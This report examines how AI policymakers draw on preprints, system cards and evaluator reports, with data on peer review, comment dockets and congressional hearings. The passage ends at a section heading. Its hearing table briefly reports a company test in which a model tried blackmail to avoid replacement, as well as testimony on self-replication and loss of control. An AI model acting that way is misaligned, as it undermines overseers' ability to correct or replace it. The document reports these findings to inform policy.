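# Policymakers' reliance on preprints, lab reports and system cards as evidence about AI risk

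## What kinds of document are at issue, and what does peer review check?

Officials who write rules for artificial intelligence get much of their evidence about what AI models can do, and what harm they might cause, from documents that no journal or conference has reviewed. Some are preprints, which are research papers that their authors make public before, or without, peer review. Others are system cards, in which a developer describes the tests, risks and safeguards of a model it is releasing. Still others are reports from testing organisations and think tanks. In peer review, independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

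A bill analysis from California cites several kinds of document together. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote it for a hearing on 11 September 2025, to explain SB 53, a bill on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their footnotes cite four papers by their addresses on arXiv, the dominant preprint server in computing, and two system cards, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They also cite an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and stories from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. A legislator reading these notes would have trouble telling which claims had passed peer review. An arXiv address doesn't show that a paper is unreviewed, since the paper may also have appeared in a journal. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of research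 cited in comments to regulators, handles this by classifying each paper as it stood on the day of the comment. It does not treat peer review as a proxy for quality.

### The documents

The seven kinds of document at issue differ in who writes them, who checks them, what an outsider can inspect and what happens when someone finds a mistake.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it before release | What outsiders can see | How errors get corrected |
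|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Researchers in universities or companies | Server moderators, who screen it but do not review it | The paper, plus any code or data the authors post | Authors post a new version or withdraw the paper |
| Conference paper | The same researchers | Usually three or more reviewers and an area chair, working to a deadline | The paper, and at some conferences the reviews | Authors revise before the final version, and later mostly through an updated preprint |
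| Journal article | The same researchers | An editor and reviewers, often over several rounds | The paper, and whatever data the journal demands | The journal publishes a correction or retraction |
| System card | The developer of the model | The developer, with any outside testers it invites | The results the developer chooses to print | The developer edits or reissues the card |
| Evaluator report | An organisation that tests models it did not build, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute | The organisation's own staff and any readers it invites | Methods and results, as far as access terms and security allow | The evaluator issues a revision or a follow-up |
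| Think-tank report | Staff or commissioned authors | Editors and any outside readers the institution picks | The sources in its notes, and data if posted | The institution posts a revised text |
| Government-commissioned synthesis | A panel of experts with an official mandate | Invited specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups | The literature it cites | The next edition or an interim update |

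Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check whether arXiv submissions are original, relevant and in proper scholarly form, and can reject them, but they do not referee the results. Authors may replace a paper with a new version at any time, so a footnote that doesn't specify the version can lead to a different text from the one the official read. If the authors withdraw a paper, arXiv leaves the original in place with a notice attached.

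The developer decides which tests to run for a system card and how much to publish. Staff of the California committee noted that such cards "vary widely in detail and depth". The bill before them would let a developer meet its disclosure duty through a system card. It would forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but allow redactions for trade secrets and security. Such a rule gives a developer a reason to be truthful, but it does not subject the tests to review by other specialists before publication.

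The International AI Safety Report is the main example of a government-commissioned synthesis. According to the UK government's notice on its procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is the one cited in the California footnotes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued an update on capabilities that October, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and Bengio and colleagues issued one on safeguards in November.

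The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes its review process in some detail. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior academics, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is more review than most journal articles get, but the writers have full discretion over the content and take up comments "where appropriate", whereas a journal's editor can refuse to publish. The procedures do allow the report to record dissenting views. The report synthesises existing research and contains no experiments of its own, so a preprint it cites is still a preprint, although informed readers thought it worth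 citing.

### What reviewers check

The review form of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, shows roughly what peer reviewers check. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2021 version. Reviewers summarised the paper, assessed its originality, quality, clarity and significance, and said whether the authors had dealt adequately with limitations and possible social harm. They scored the paper from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only confidence level 5 describes a reviewer who has "checked the math/other details carefully", and levels 1 to 3 explicitly describe one who has not. The form had no field for whether the reviewer had run the code.

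Reviewers did this unpaid, and their reviews are short. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, as reviewers saw them. The papers averaged about 15,300 words with appendices, and the human reviews averaged 454. Reviewer reports for the journal *Nature Communications* averaged 550 words. Human reviewers asked for clarifications and wording changes more often than AI systems given the same papers did, and for new experiments less often.

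A reviewer can judge whether a test was well designed, whether the statistics support the conclusion and whether the authors overlooked earlier work. Reviewers rarely rerun the experiment, and with frontier models they often cannot, because a developer may run its most important tests on a model it has not yet released or on a version that never leaves the company. Reviewers of such papers have to trust the recorded outputs, as other readers do.

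### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a paper's verdict depends on who reviews it, by sending the same papers to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly picked 170 of 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two committees, which judged the papers independently. Of these papers, 166 completed the process. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the test as chairs in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. They duplicated a tenth of the submissions and did not tell reviewers that second copies existed.

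| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee, then, would have rejected about half the accepted papers. If anything, the 2021 disagreement rate is slightly too low, because its total of 882 papers includes 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and none of these count as disagreements. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that received two decisions.

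Two committees can disagree about a paper without disagreeing about whether it is true, because they award scarce conference places partly for novelty and interest. When the 2021 chairs asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, the reviewers said in 48% of their responses that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Counting such borderline cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. Split decisions are more worrying when one committee found a faulty proof, a flaw in the method or close earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they judged that each had a fatal flaw.

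To find the source of the inconsistency, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, a reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Once they removed the harshness term, the other two had nearly equal variance (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also followed the papers for seven years. Scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but had no significant correlation among accepted papers. The two chairs acknowledge that citations are a crude measure of worth, but both results fit their conclusion that the process was good at spotting poor papers and bad at picking out the best ones. Acceptance therefore gives an official some protection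 against obviously weak work, but little help in judging which of two accepted papers deserves more belief. Rejection is also weaker evidence against a paper than it seems.

### How computing came to publish first

arXiv began in 1991 as a central home for the preprints that physicists were already sending one another by email. It now holds more than 3 million submissions, and computer science contributes the largest share of new ones each month, according to *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026). The habit suited computing well. Most academic fields rely on journals, but computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines and low acceptance rates. A rejected paper has to wait for the next one, and a rival may get there first.

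Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about why they post preprints. Nine described preprinting as a norm of their community. Others cited fear of being scooped, job applications, and a lack of trust in the review system. One recalled that the main conference in their branch of language research used to forbid preprints in the two months before submission, to protect anonymity, but had recently dropped the rule. The interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but they do show that preprints carry little stigma in these fields, unlike in biotechnology, where one interviewee's former adviser had not let her post her master's thesis.

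Most of these papers are eventually reviewed. Of the computer science preprints posted between 2008 and 2017, 77% later appeared in a publication. A reader who sees an unreviewed paper cited in a footnote cannot tell from the page whether it is awaiting review, was rejected, or was never submitted.

In 2025, a flood of low-effort AI-generated papers led arXiv to require that computer science survey articles and position papers pass peer review elsewhere before it accepts them, 404 Media reported. For these papers alone, a recent arXiv listing implies that reviewers have seen them.

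Conferences face the same surge in submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. ICLR went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. STOC responded by capping each author at five papers, naming the authors, making every submission public and requiring a video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. STOC's original call told authors to post on arXiv before the deadline, but the organisers later took over the posting themselves. Under both arrangements,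 publication before review is a requirement for submission, where it used to be a habit.

Other venues are changing their rules on authorship. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) replaced a ban on AI-generated text at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, with a requirement to disclose it. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI tools too. They also examined the policies of 63 AI and language conferences in May 2026 and found that 13 prohibited AI in reviewing and 17 had no policy.

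### Four properties

People who ask for peer-reviewed evidence usually want independence, replication, transparency and expert scrutiny. Peer review provides a modest amount of expert scrutiny and only incidentally provides the other three.

A study is independent if the people who conducted it do not stand to gain from its result. Peer review adds independent readers but does not make the study itself independent. A developer's employees can publish in a good journal about their employer's model, but people with a stake in the result still chose the tests. An evaluator with no stake in the model is independent even if its report never appears in a journal, although it may still need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model.

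Replication means that someone has repeated the work and got the same answer. For example, the 2021 NeurIPS chairs repeated their predecessors' experiment, found nearly the same rate of disagreement, and released the result as a blog post and then on arXiv, neither of which involves peer review. That repetition is a better reason to believe the figure than three reviewers' approval of a single study would have been. The work is weaker on independence, because the chairs were studying their own conference.

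Peer review also falls short on transparency, which would let outsiders inspect the data and methods for themselves. The 2021 records identified individual reviewers and authors, so only the chairs, their workflow manager and staff of the reviewing platform could see the full set. A preprint released with its code and data is more open than those records, and more open than a journal article about a company's model that outsiders cannot use.

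Documents published outside journals can receive more expert scrutiny than journal articles. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, while about three review a typical conference paper. A preprint with a striking claim may attract even more readers within days. But those readers don't have to write reviews, and committee staff who cite the preprint may never hear about the problems readers found.

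## How much of the AI research put before officials is unreviewed?

About two in five research citations in the written comments on AI that companies, universities and others send to US federal agencies are to preprints, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington. This is the most direct count so far of unreviewed AI research sent to officials. Nobody appears to have made an equivalent count for the documents that governments write about AI themselves. Another figure, a rise in preprint citations from 5% to 40% over ten years, almost certainly describes academic papers rather than government documents.

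### Comments to federal agencies

US law generally requires an agency planning a rule to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them before deciding. Agencies also request information before proposing anything. Each proposal or request has a docket, a file of the comments received, usually on a public website.

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish these notices, for eight terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". They read the 208 results and kept the dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. That left 40 dockets from 10 agencies, with 13,698 comments.

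The team then set aside 10,452 comments, about three-quarters of the total, because they were under two pages long. Individuals had written roughly 80% of these, and most of the rest were form letters. The team also dropped near-identical submissions from mass campaigns, files with no readable text, and all attachments. Businesses were the largest group among those who wrote the remaining 2,664 comments. Short comments probably contain few citations, so leaving them out may not change the preprint share much. Dropping the attachments could matter more, since some were research papers that commenters wanted the agency to read.

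Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, extracted the citations by copying out each sentence that carried a link, footnote or reference, together with the source. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments that they had marked up by hand. Depending on the kind of citation, 80% to 82% of what the model returned matched the hand-marked version, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations in the comments. These error rates are fairly high, but they would distort the preprint share only if the model handled preprints better or worse than journal articles.

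The team then sorted 26,540 cited sources by type. Simple rules classified most of them. For instance, an arXiv address marked a research article, and a .gov address marked a government resource. For 2,714 sources that the rules could not classify, the team had another model, Claude Opus 5, search the web to identify them. They kept only the answers in which it reported high confidence. Of the 623 kept answers they checked by hand, 620 were right.

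| Type of source | Number | Share of all sources |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 14,403 | 54% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government resources | 5,095 | 19% |
| Legal citations | 1,678 | 6% |

Finally, the team checked bibliographic databases to see whether each research article had passed peer review by the day of the comment. Preprints accounted for 1,867 of 4,451 citations, or 41.9%. The team presumably could not establish a status for the other 900 or so. A hand check of 180 papers confirmed the status of 169. If preprints and reviewed papers were misclassified at the same rate, the true share would be about 41%, so these errors would make little difference.

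The 1,867 citations were to 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues compare this with a rate of up to 66% for computer science preprints in general and suggest that many of the recent papers have not had time to get through review. Some of the remaining 520 preprints may never pass peer review.

The figure of 41.9% covers only research articles, so it understates how much of the evidence in these comments was unreviewed. A system card on a developer's site or a report on an evaluator's site would normally count as a website. The researchers separated out news, social media and educational sites, but acknowledge that they do not know what is in the remaining 9,716 web sources, which may include anything from technical reports to company blog posts. Peer-reviewed articles made up about a tenth of all the sources cited, or 13%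 if every paper of unknown status had passed review. Statutes are not expected to go through peer review, but the proportion is still no higher than 18% when legal and government sources are excluded.

### Who cites research, and whose research it is

Some people worry that companies might gain control of AI regulation by flooding agencies with technical material that only the companies can produce or interpret. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner named this "information capture". Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in the comments. Businesses cited fewer sources of every type than universities and civil society groups did, and the gap was especially large for research.

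The first two columns of figures below compare comments of equal length, with businesses set at 1. The last two cover only citations to research articles.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Research citations to the commenter's own work | Preprints among those self-citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 117 of 748 (15.6%) | 75 (64.1%) |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 462 of 1,146 (40.3%) | 178 (38.5%) |
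| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 179 of 1,302 (13.7%) | 87 (48.6%) |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 27 of 173 (15.6%) | 5 (18.5%) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 | 7 of 443 (1.6%) | 2 (28.6%) |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | not reported | not reported |

Trade associations cited about as little research as the firms they often represent, but more than three times as much law and more than twice as many government sources. The researchers suggest that companies speak from experience while their associations make the legal case. They also point out that companies have lobbyists, the press and invitations to testify before Congress. These channels give industry other ways to influence what regulators believe, so firms that have them have less need to support their points with citations.

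The raw share of research citations that were preprints ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups. These differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for comment length and gave each organisation its own baseline, which keeps one prolific organisation that often cites preprints from making its whole sector appear to favour them. The groups may still differ, though. There were so few government commenters that the odds of their research citations being preprints could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of those for businesses to slightly higher. Every group cited preprints, so an agency that discounted them would weaken the evidence of both companies and their critics.

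Of 779 commenters, 55.8% also cited themselves at least once. The researchers counted a self-citation when the source was on the commenter's own website or when one of a paper's authors belonged to the commenter's organisation, as when OpenAI cites a paper by OpenAI staff. Just 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 54.8%. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. After correction for multiple comparisons, no type of commenter, including industry, was reliably more likely than another to cite itself.

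Most self-citations seem to have pointed to web pages, since only 792 of them appear in the breakdown of research articles. In that breakdown, 75 of businesses' 117 self-citations (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Self-citation of a preprint should concern a regulator most, because neither an independent author nor a reviewer has vouched for the claim. The numbers are small, though, and a few firms with large research departments could account for most of them. Tran and colleagues present the pattern only as a direction for further study.

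Businesses' own preprints made up 10% of all the research they cited, so the 64.1% is not a share of that total. Universities' own preprints made up nearly 16% of the research they cited. The table shows that universities cite their own research far more often than businesses do, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses do so most often. The university figure may be somewhat too high, because databases record authors' affiliations more completely for research articles than for web pages. Across all organisations, roughly a fifth of preprint citations were to the commenter's own work, so commenters were mostly passing on unreviewed findings that somebody else had produced.

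None of this shows what regulators did with the evidence. The researchers did not examine why commenters cited a paper, so a preprint that someone attacked counts the same as one that someone relied on. They also could not trace effects on final rules, because many of the dockets have not produced any. They cite research on rulemaking in general that suggests what to expect. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments in order to reject them and build a record that will stand up in court. A preprint could therefore appear in the official account of a rule without having influenced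 the rule.

The study is itself a preprint, and it has unresolved problems that a careful reviewer would probably raise. For example, its main text describes 40 dockets, while one of its statistical tables lists 26. The comparisons between types of commenter depend on the study's statistical model, so they deserve somewhat less confidence than the preprint share, which is a simple count.

### The academic literature on AI policy

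Tran and colleagues note that their 41.9% closely matches an earlier result from Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne's *Shifting 'AI Policy' Preprints and Citation Trends* (2025), which covers the United States, Britain, the European Union and South Korea. According to Tran and colleagues, Suh and Byrne found that the citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Most readers would take that phrase to mean papers from ministries, regulators and legislatures, in which case governments would have become eight times as reliant on unreviewed research within a decade.

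An earlier study by the same first author points to a different meaning. For *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the words "AI" and "policy" and counted the papers that cited at least one item from arXiv. They state that they did not study official policy documents or government publications. The table gives their results for selected years; the last column pools the three regions.

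| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% | 38.5% |

The pooled figures rise from about 4% to about 38%, close enough to Suh and Byrne's 5% and 40% that both studies are very likely measuring the academic literature. If so, the rise reflects the citation habits of scholars who write about AI policy. Officials may read those scholars and pick up preprints from their reference lists, but the figures do not show that they do.

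The match with the 41.9% is also a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. Suh and colleagues measured the share of papers that cited any preprint, while Tran and colleagues measured the share of research citations that were to preprints. If ten papers have 50 references each and four of them cite one preprint apiece, the preprint rate is 40% on the first measure and under 1% on the second. The two studies also define a preprint differently. Suh and colleagues counted any reference to arXiv, even if the cited paper had since appeared at a conference, and did not count preprints on other servers.

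Their search terms are a further problem, because a search for "AI" and "policy" would probably pick up technical papers that have nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, and almost everyone in that field cites arXiv.

The figures for 2024 also cast doubt on a steady rise. In the United States, the number of papers that matched the search grew by 453 over the previous year, but the number citing a preprint grew by only 35, so the share citing one fell by nearly 13 percentage points. The study's text also does not always match its tables. One passage gives Europe's rate for 2024 as 48.1%, but the counts in the table, 633 papers out of 1,647, give 38.4%.

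Even with these faults, the literature on AI policy seems to rely on preprints more than most. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) provides a rough baseline from the reference lists of long-established journals in all fields and six major preprint servers. The share of articles citing at least one preprint peaked at nearly 20% in 2021, when the pooled rate for AI and policy was 38%. The study also found that a growing share of these citations went to preprints that no journal had published, and that the growing supply of preprints did not explain the shift.

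### Governments' own documents

No one has published a count of how often governments' own documents on AI cite preprints. Suh and colleagues give no numbers but say that two US documents cite them: the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

Most large studies of citations in policy can miss some of the research that officials cite, because they rely on Overton, a commercial index of documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined some 17.5 million documents in Overton, about 86% of them from governments. Overton had found references to scholarly work in only 7.7% of the total. According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*,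 the software picks out passages that look like references and searches for them in Crossref, a registry of identifiers for scholarly publications. Overton cannot match a paper that is missing from Crossref unless it has indexed that paper as a policy document.

arXiv registers its identifiers with a different body, DataCite, as the arXiv listing for the paper by Murat and colleagues itself shows. An agency's footnote to a paper that exists only on arXiv will therefore usually leave no trace in the database. If the paper also has a journal version, the software may match the footnote to that version, and what the official read as a preprint will look like a reviewed article. The problem falls heavily on AI because arXiv is the field's main server. Preprints in medicine and the social sciences do show up. Even within Crossref the sorting takes work: Overton's founder, Euan Adie, complained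 in Crossref's *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents* (2024) that preprints were harder to find than he had expected, because the label for the type of item was not enough.

Other large studies do not count citations to preprints separately. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of 18 million publications in Web of Science, but their design leaves out papers available only as preprints. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, gathered more than 1.2 million government documents but grouped preprints with journal articles and working papers. They found that 52% of the government documents with at least one traceable reference cited no scholarship, whether peer-reviewed or not, and cited only other policy documents,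 mostly from government agencies.

Health is the only field with usable counts, and they date from the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 Overton, which runs the index, examined 4,372 policy documents on the virus. Its report, *Who are COVID-19 guidelines & policy documents citing?* (2020), says that policy documents did not usually cite preprints outside economics, but in this set the medical preprint server medRxiv ranked fifth among all journals and servers by the number of different papers cited. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* followed 66 studies that existed both as a preprint and as a journal article. Policy documents had cited nine of the preprints and ten of the articles.

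The clearest count from a government's own series comes from the *COVID-19 Science Update*, a digest of new research from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Otridge, Ogden and colleagues (2022), in *Publication and Impact of Preprints Included in the First 100 Editions*, found that 275 of its 1,971 items, or 14%, were preprints, and that 152 of them had reached a journal by August 2021. The share of preprints rose from 6% in the 2020 editions to about 27%, by subtraction, in those from January to July 2021. Otridge and colleagues worked at the CDC and were assessing the agency's own selection, which they judged to be good. The digest's editors also picked papers that officials ought to know about and did not have to base a decision on them, as the writers of a rule or guidance would.

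## What evidence do witnesses and members cite in US congressional hearings?

Witnesses who testify to Congress about AI risk rely mostly on company tests, what they have seen at work and the judgement of eminent scientists. They rarely name a published paper. Members cite newspapers, research groups and occasionally a system card. They ask who owns a witness's company or what the witness stands to gain, but in transcripts and accounts of three prominent hearings between 2023 and 2025, nobody asked whether a piece of research had been peer reviewed.

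### How a hearing takes evidence

A committee's majority, led by the chair, chooses most of the witnesses and normally lets the minority invite at least one. *Shaping Tomorrow*, the U.S. House of Representatives' record of a September 2025 hearing, labels Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, the "Minority Witness". Each witness submits a written statement in advance, which may have footnotes, and then summarises it aloud in about five minutes. The sources in Turner Lee's (2025) footnotes include a report by the consultancy McKinsey and a *Washington Post* story about companies that require their staff to use AI.

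Federal courts' rules of evidence do not apply to congressional committees. A judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, but committees have no such test, and witnesses don't have to say whether anyone has reviewed the research they cite. Some committees put witnesses under oath, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but an honest witness can still report a result that turns out to be wrong.

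The published record also includes documents that members submit, which the chair accepts unless someone objects. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Senator Josh Hawley submitted a *Wall Street Journal* story about contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and abusive text for OpenAI. In September 2025, Representative Burlison submitted an article by Google about its coding agent, AlphaEvolve. Members can also send written questions after a hearing, and the answers may arrive much later. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied 11 weeks after testifying. A document's presence in the hearing record therefore shows that someone supplied it, but not whether the committee checked it.

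### Claims and their support at three hearings

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first of the three hearings on 25 July 2023. The subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the official transcript (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

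On 17 September 2024, the same subcommittee questioned four people with inside knowledge of AI companies: William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google; David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta; and Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) is a lightly edited text of that session.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which covers competition with China, held the third hearing on 25 June 2025. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy.

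The table sorts the main claims about risk by the support each speaker gave. Clark's claims come from his written statement, and the rest come from spoken remarks.

| Hearing | Claim | Speaker | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI tools can supply some of the expert knowledge needed to make a biological weapon | Amodei | Company test |
| July 2023 | AI could match human intelligence within a few years or decades | Bengio | Authority: his own revised estimate and those of other leading researchers |
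| July 2023 | Machines that surpass people may take control | Russell | Authority: a 1951 warning from Alan Turing |
| July 2023 | AI can write disinformation tailored to each of a million people | Russell | Authority: his own expert judgement |
| September 2024 | Hundreds of OpenAI employees could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders | Personal experience |
| September 2024 | A new OpenAI model can help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Saunders | Company test |
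| September 2024 | Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board | Toner | Press reports |
| September 2024 | Technology companies have cut their trust and safety teams | Harris | Personal experience and an outside organisation's report |
| September 2024 | AI training data contain images of child sexual abuse | Senator Blumenthal | Report from a Stanford research group |
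| June 2025 | A model may try blackmail to avoid being replaced | Clark | Company test |
| June 2025 | Testing can miss some dangers in a model | Clark | Preprint |
| June 2025 | A Chinese model seldom refuses questions about biological weapons | Clark | Company test |
| June 2025 | Smugglers took about 100,000 advanced AI chips to China in a year | Beall | Think-tank report |
| June 2025 | People may lose control of very advanced AI | Beall | Authority: Nobel and Turing Award winners |

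No speaker supported any of these claims by naming a peer-reviewed paper. Mitchell named one, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she and her co-authors had presented at a conference in 2021, but she mentioned it while describing her career. Spoken remarks can understate the research behind a claim, however. In the official record of the 2023 hearing, Amodei's written statement is six pages long, Bengio's is 14 and Russell's is 21, so each has far more room for sources than a short speech.

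### July 2023: a study that few people had seen

Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said AI tools could already fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years they would fill in all of them and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

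These two claims need different kinds of support. Other specialists could check the first, a test result, if they had the questions and answers. The second is a forecast, which even a perfect study of the models of 2023 could not have confirmed. In his spoken remarks Amodei gave no scores, did not say how many experts took part and did not compare the models with an ordinary internet search. He said that Anthropic had briefed US officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting", and was starting to share its findings with other developers. The public had only his summary until the following day, when Anthropic posted its own online, also without detailed results.

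By the June 2025 hearing, Anthropic was giving Congress test scores. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored about 50 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, and that the newer Claude Sonnet 4 had scored more than 80. This fits Amodei's prediction that models would improve quickly. But the scores come from the same company, and a high score on such tests does not establish that a novice could make a weapon.

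Members sometimes repeated the witnesses' forecasts with less caution. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the panel that everyone agreed superhuman AI was not decades away, and added, "We're perhaps just a couple of years away." Bengio replied that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Quoting only Blumenthal would therefore suggest much more agreement than the witnesses expressed.

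Blumenthal also used a system card as evidence. He noted that Anthropic had tested Claude for the risk of self-replication and inferred that the company must "share the concern that these systems may get out of control". A system card can be quite good evidence of a developer's concerns, which is how he used it, but it is weaker evidence that a model is safe, since that depends on how good the tests were.

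Russell's experience suggests one reason officials have so little independent research to draw on. He said he spent three years negotiating a research collaboration with a large social media platform before the company pulled out. An official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development told him that about nine others had reported the same thing. Without access to a company's data or models, academics cannot produce the studies that journals review.

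### September 2024: what insiders had seen

Saunders testified that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems. A scientific paper is unlikely to contain such a claim, and peer reviewers could not check it, but an investigator could by examining security records and interviewing other employees. Saunders's personal experience is strong evidence here because he was in a position to know, although it covers only one company, up to his resignation in February 2024.

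His insider status adds nothing to some of his other claims. Days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders called it the first system to show steps towards biological-weapons risk. He had left the company seven months earlier and was repeating a test result from the model's published system card, though a listener could easily have taken it for an insider's observation.

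Toner had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023 but owed the company confidentiality, so when Blumenthal asked for examples of fragile safety procedures, she gave incidents that the press had already covered. One was the release of GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India before a board set up by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved it. Another was a rushed launch after she had left. Her testimony adds some weight to the first example, because she was on the board at about that time and chose to repeat it under oath, but not to the second.

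The hearing also let senators check earlier testimony. Hawley read out OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's assurance that the company tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before every release. Toner said the company's work could accurately be described that way. She said the real questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had, none of which the assurance addressed.

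Mitchell explained the origin of model cards, the forerunners of today's system cards. Technology companies reward employees for launching things, so she and her colleagues designed a document that a team could launch, stating what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. The format was therefore meant to change developers' behaviour from within, and she mentioned no outside check.

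Members also cited their own sources. Blumenthal cited a report from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, which had found thousands of known images of child sexual abuse in AI training data. He also cited a survey by Thorn, an organisation that fights child exploitation, in which one in ten preteens and teens said that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children. In Hendrix's transcript, he then describes the same result as one in ten saying "they'd use these tools" themselves. This is far more alarming, and the survey as he first described it does not support it. Unless the transcript is wrong, the mistake was made at the hearing, and peer review of the survey could not have prevented it.

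### June 2025: a company's tests of itself and a rival

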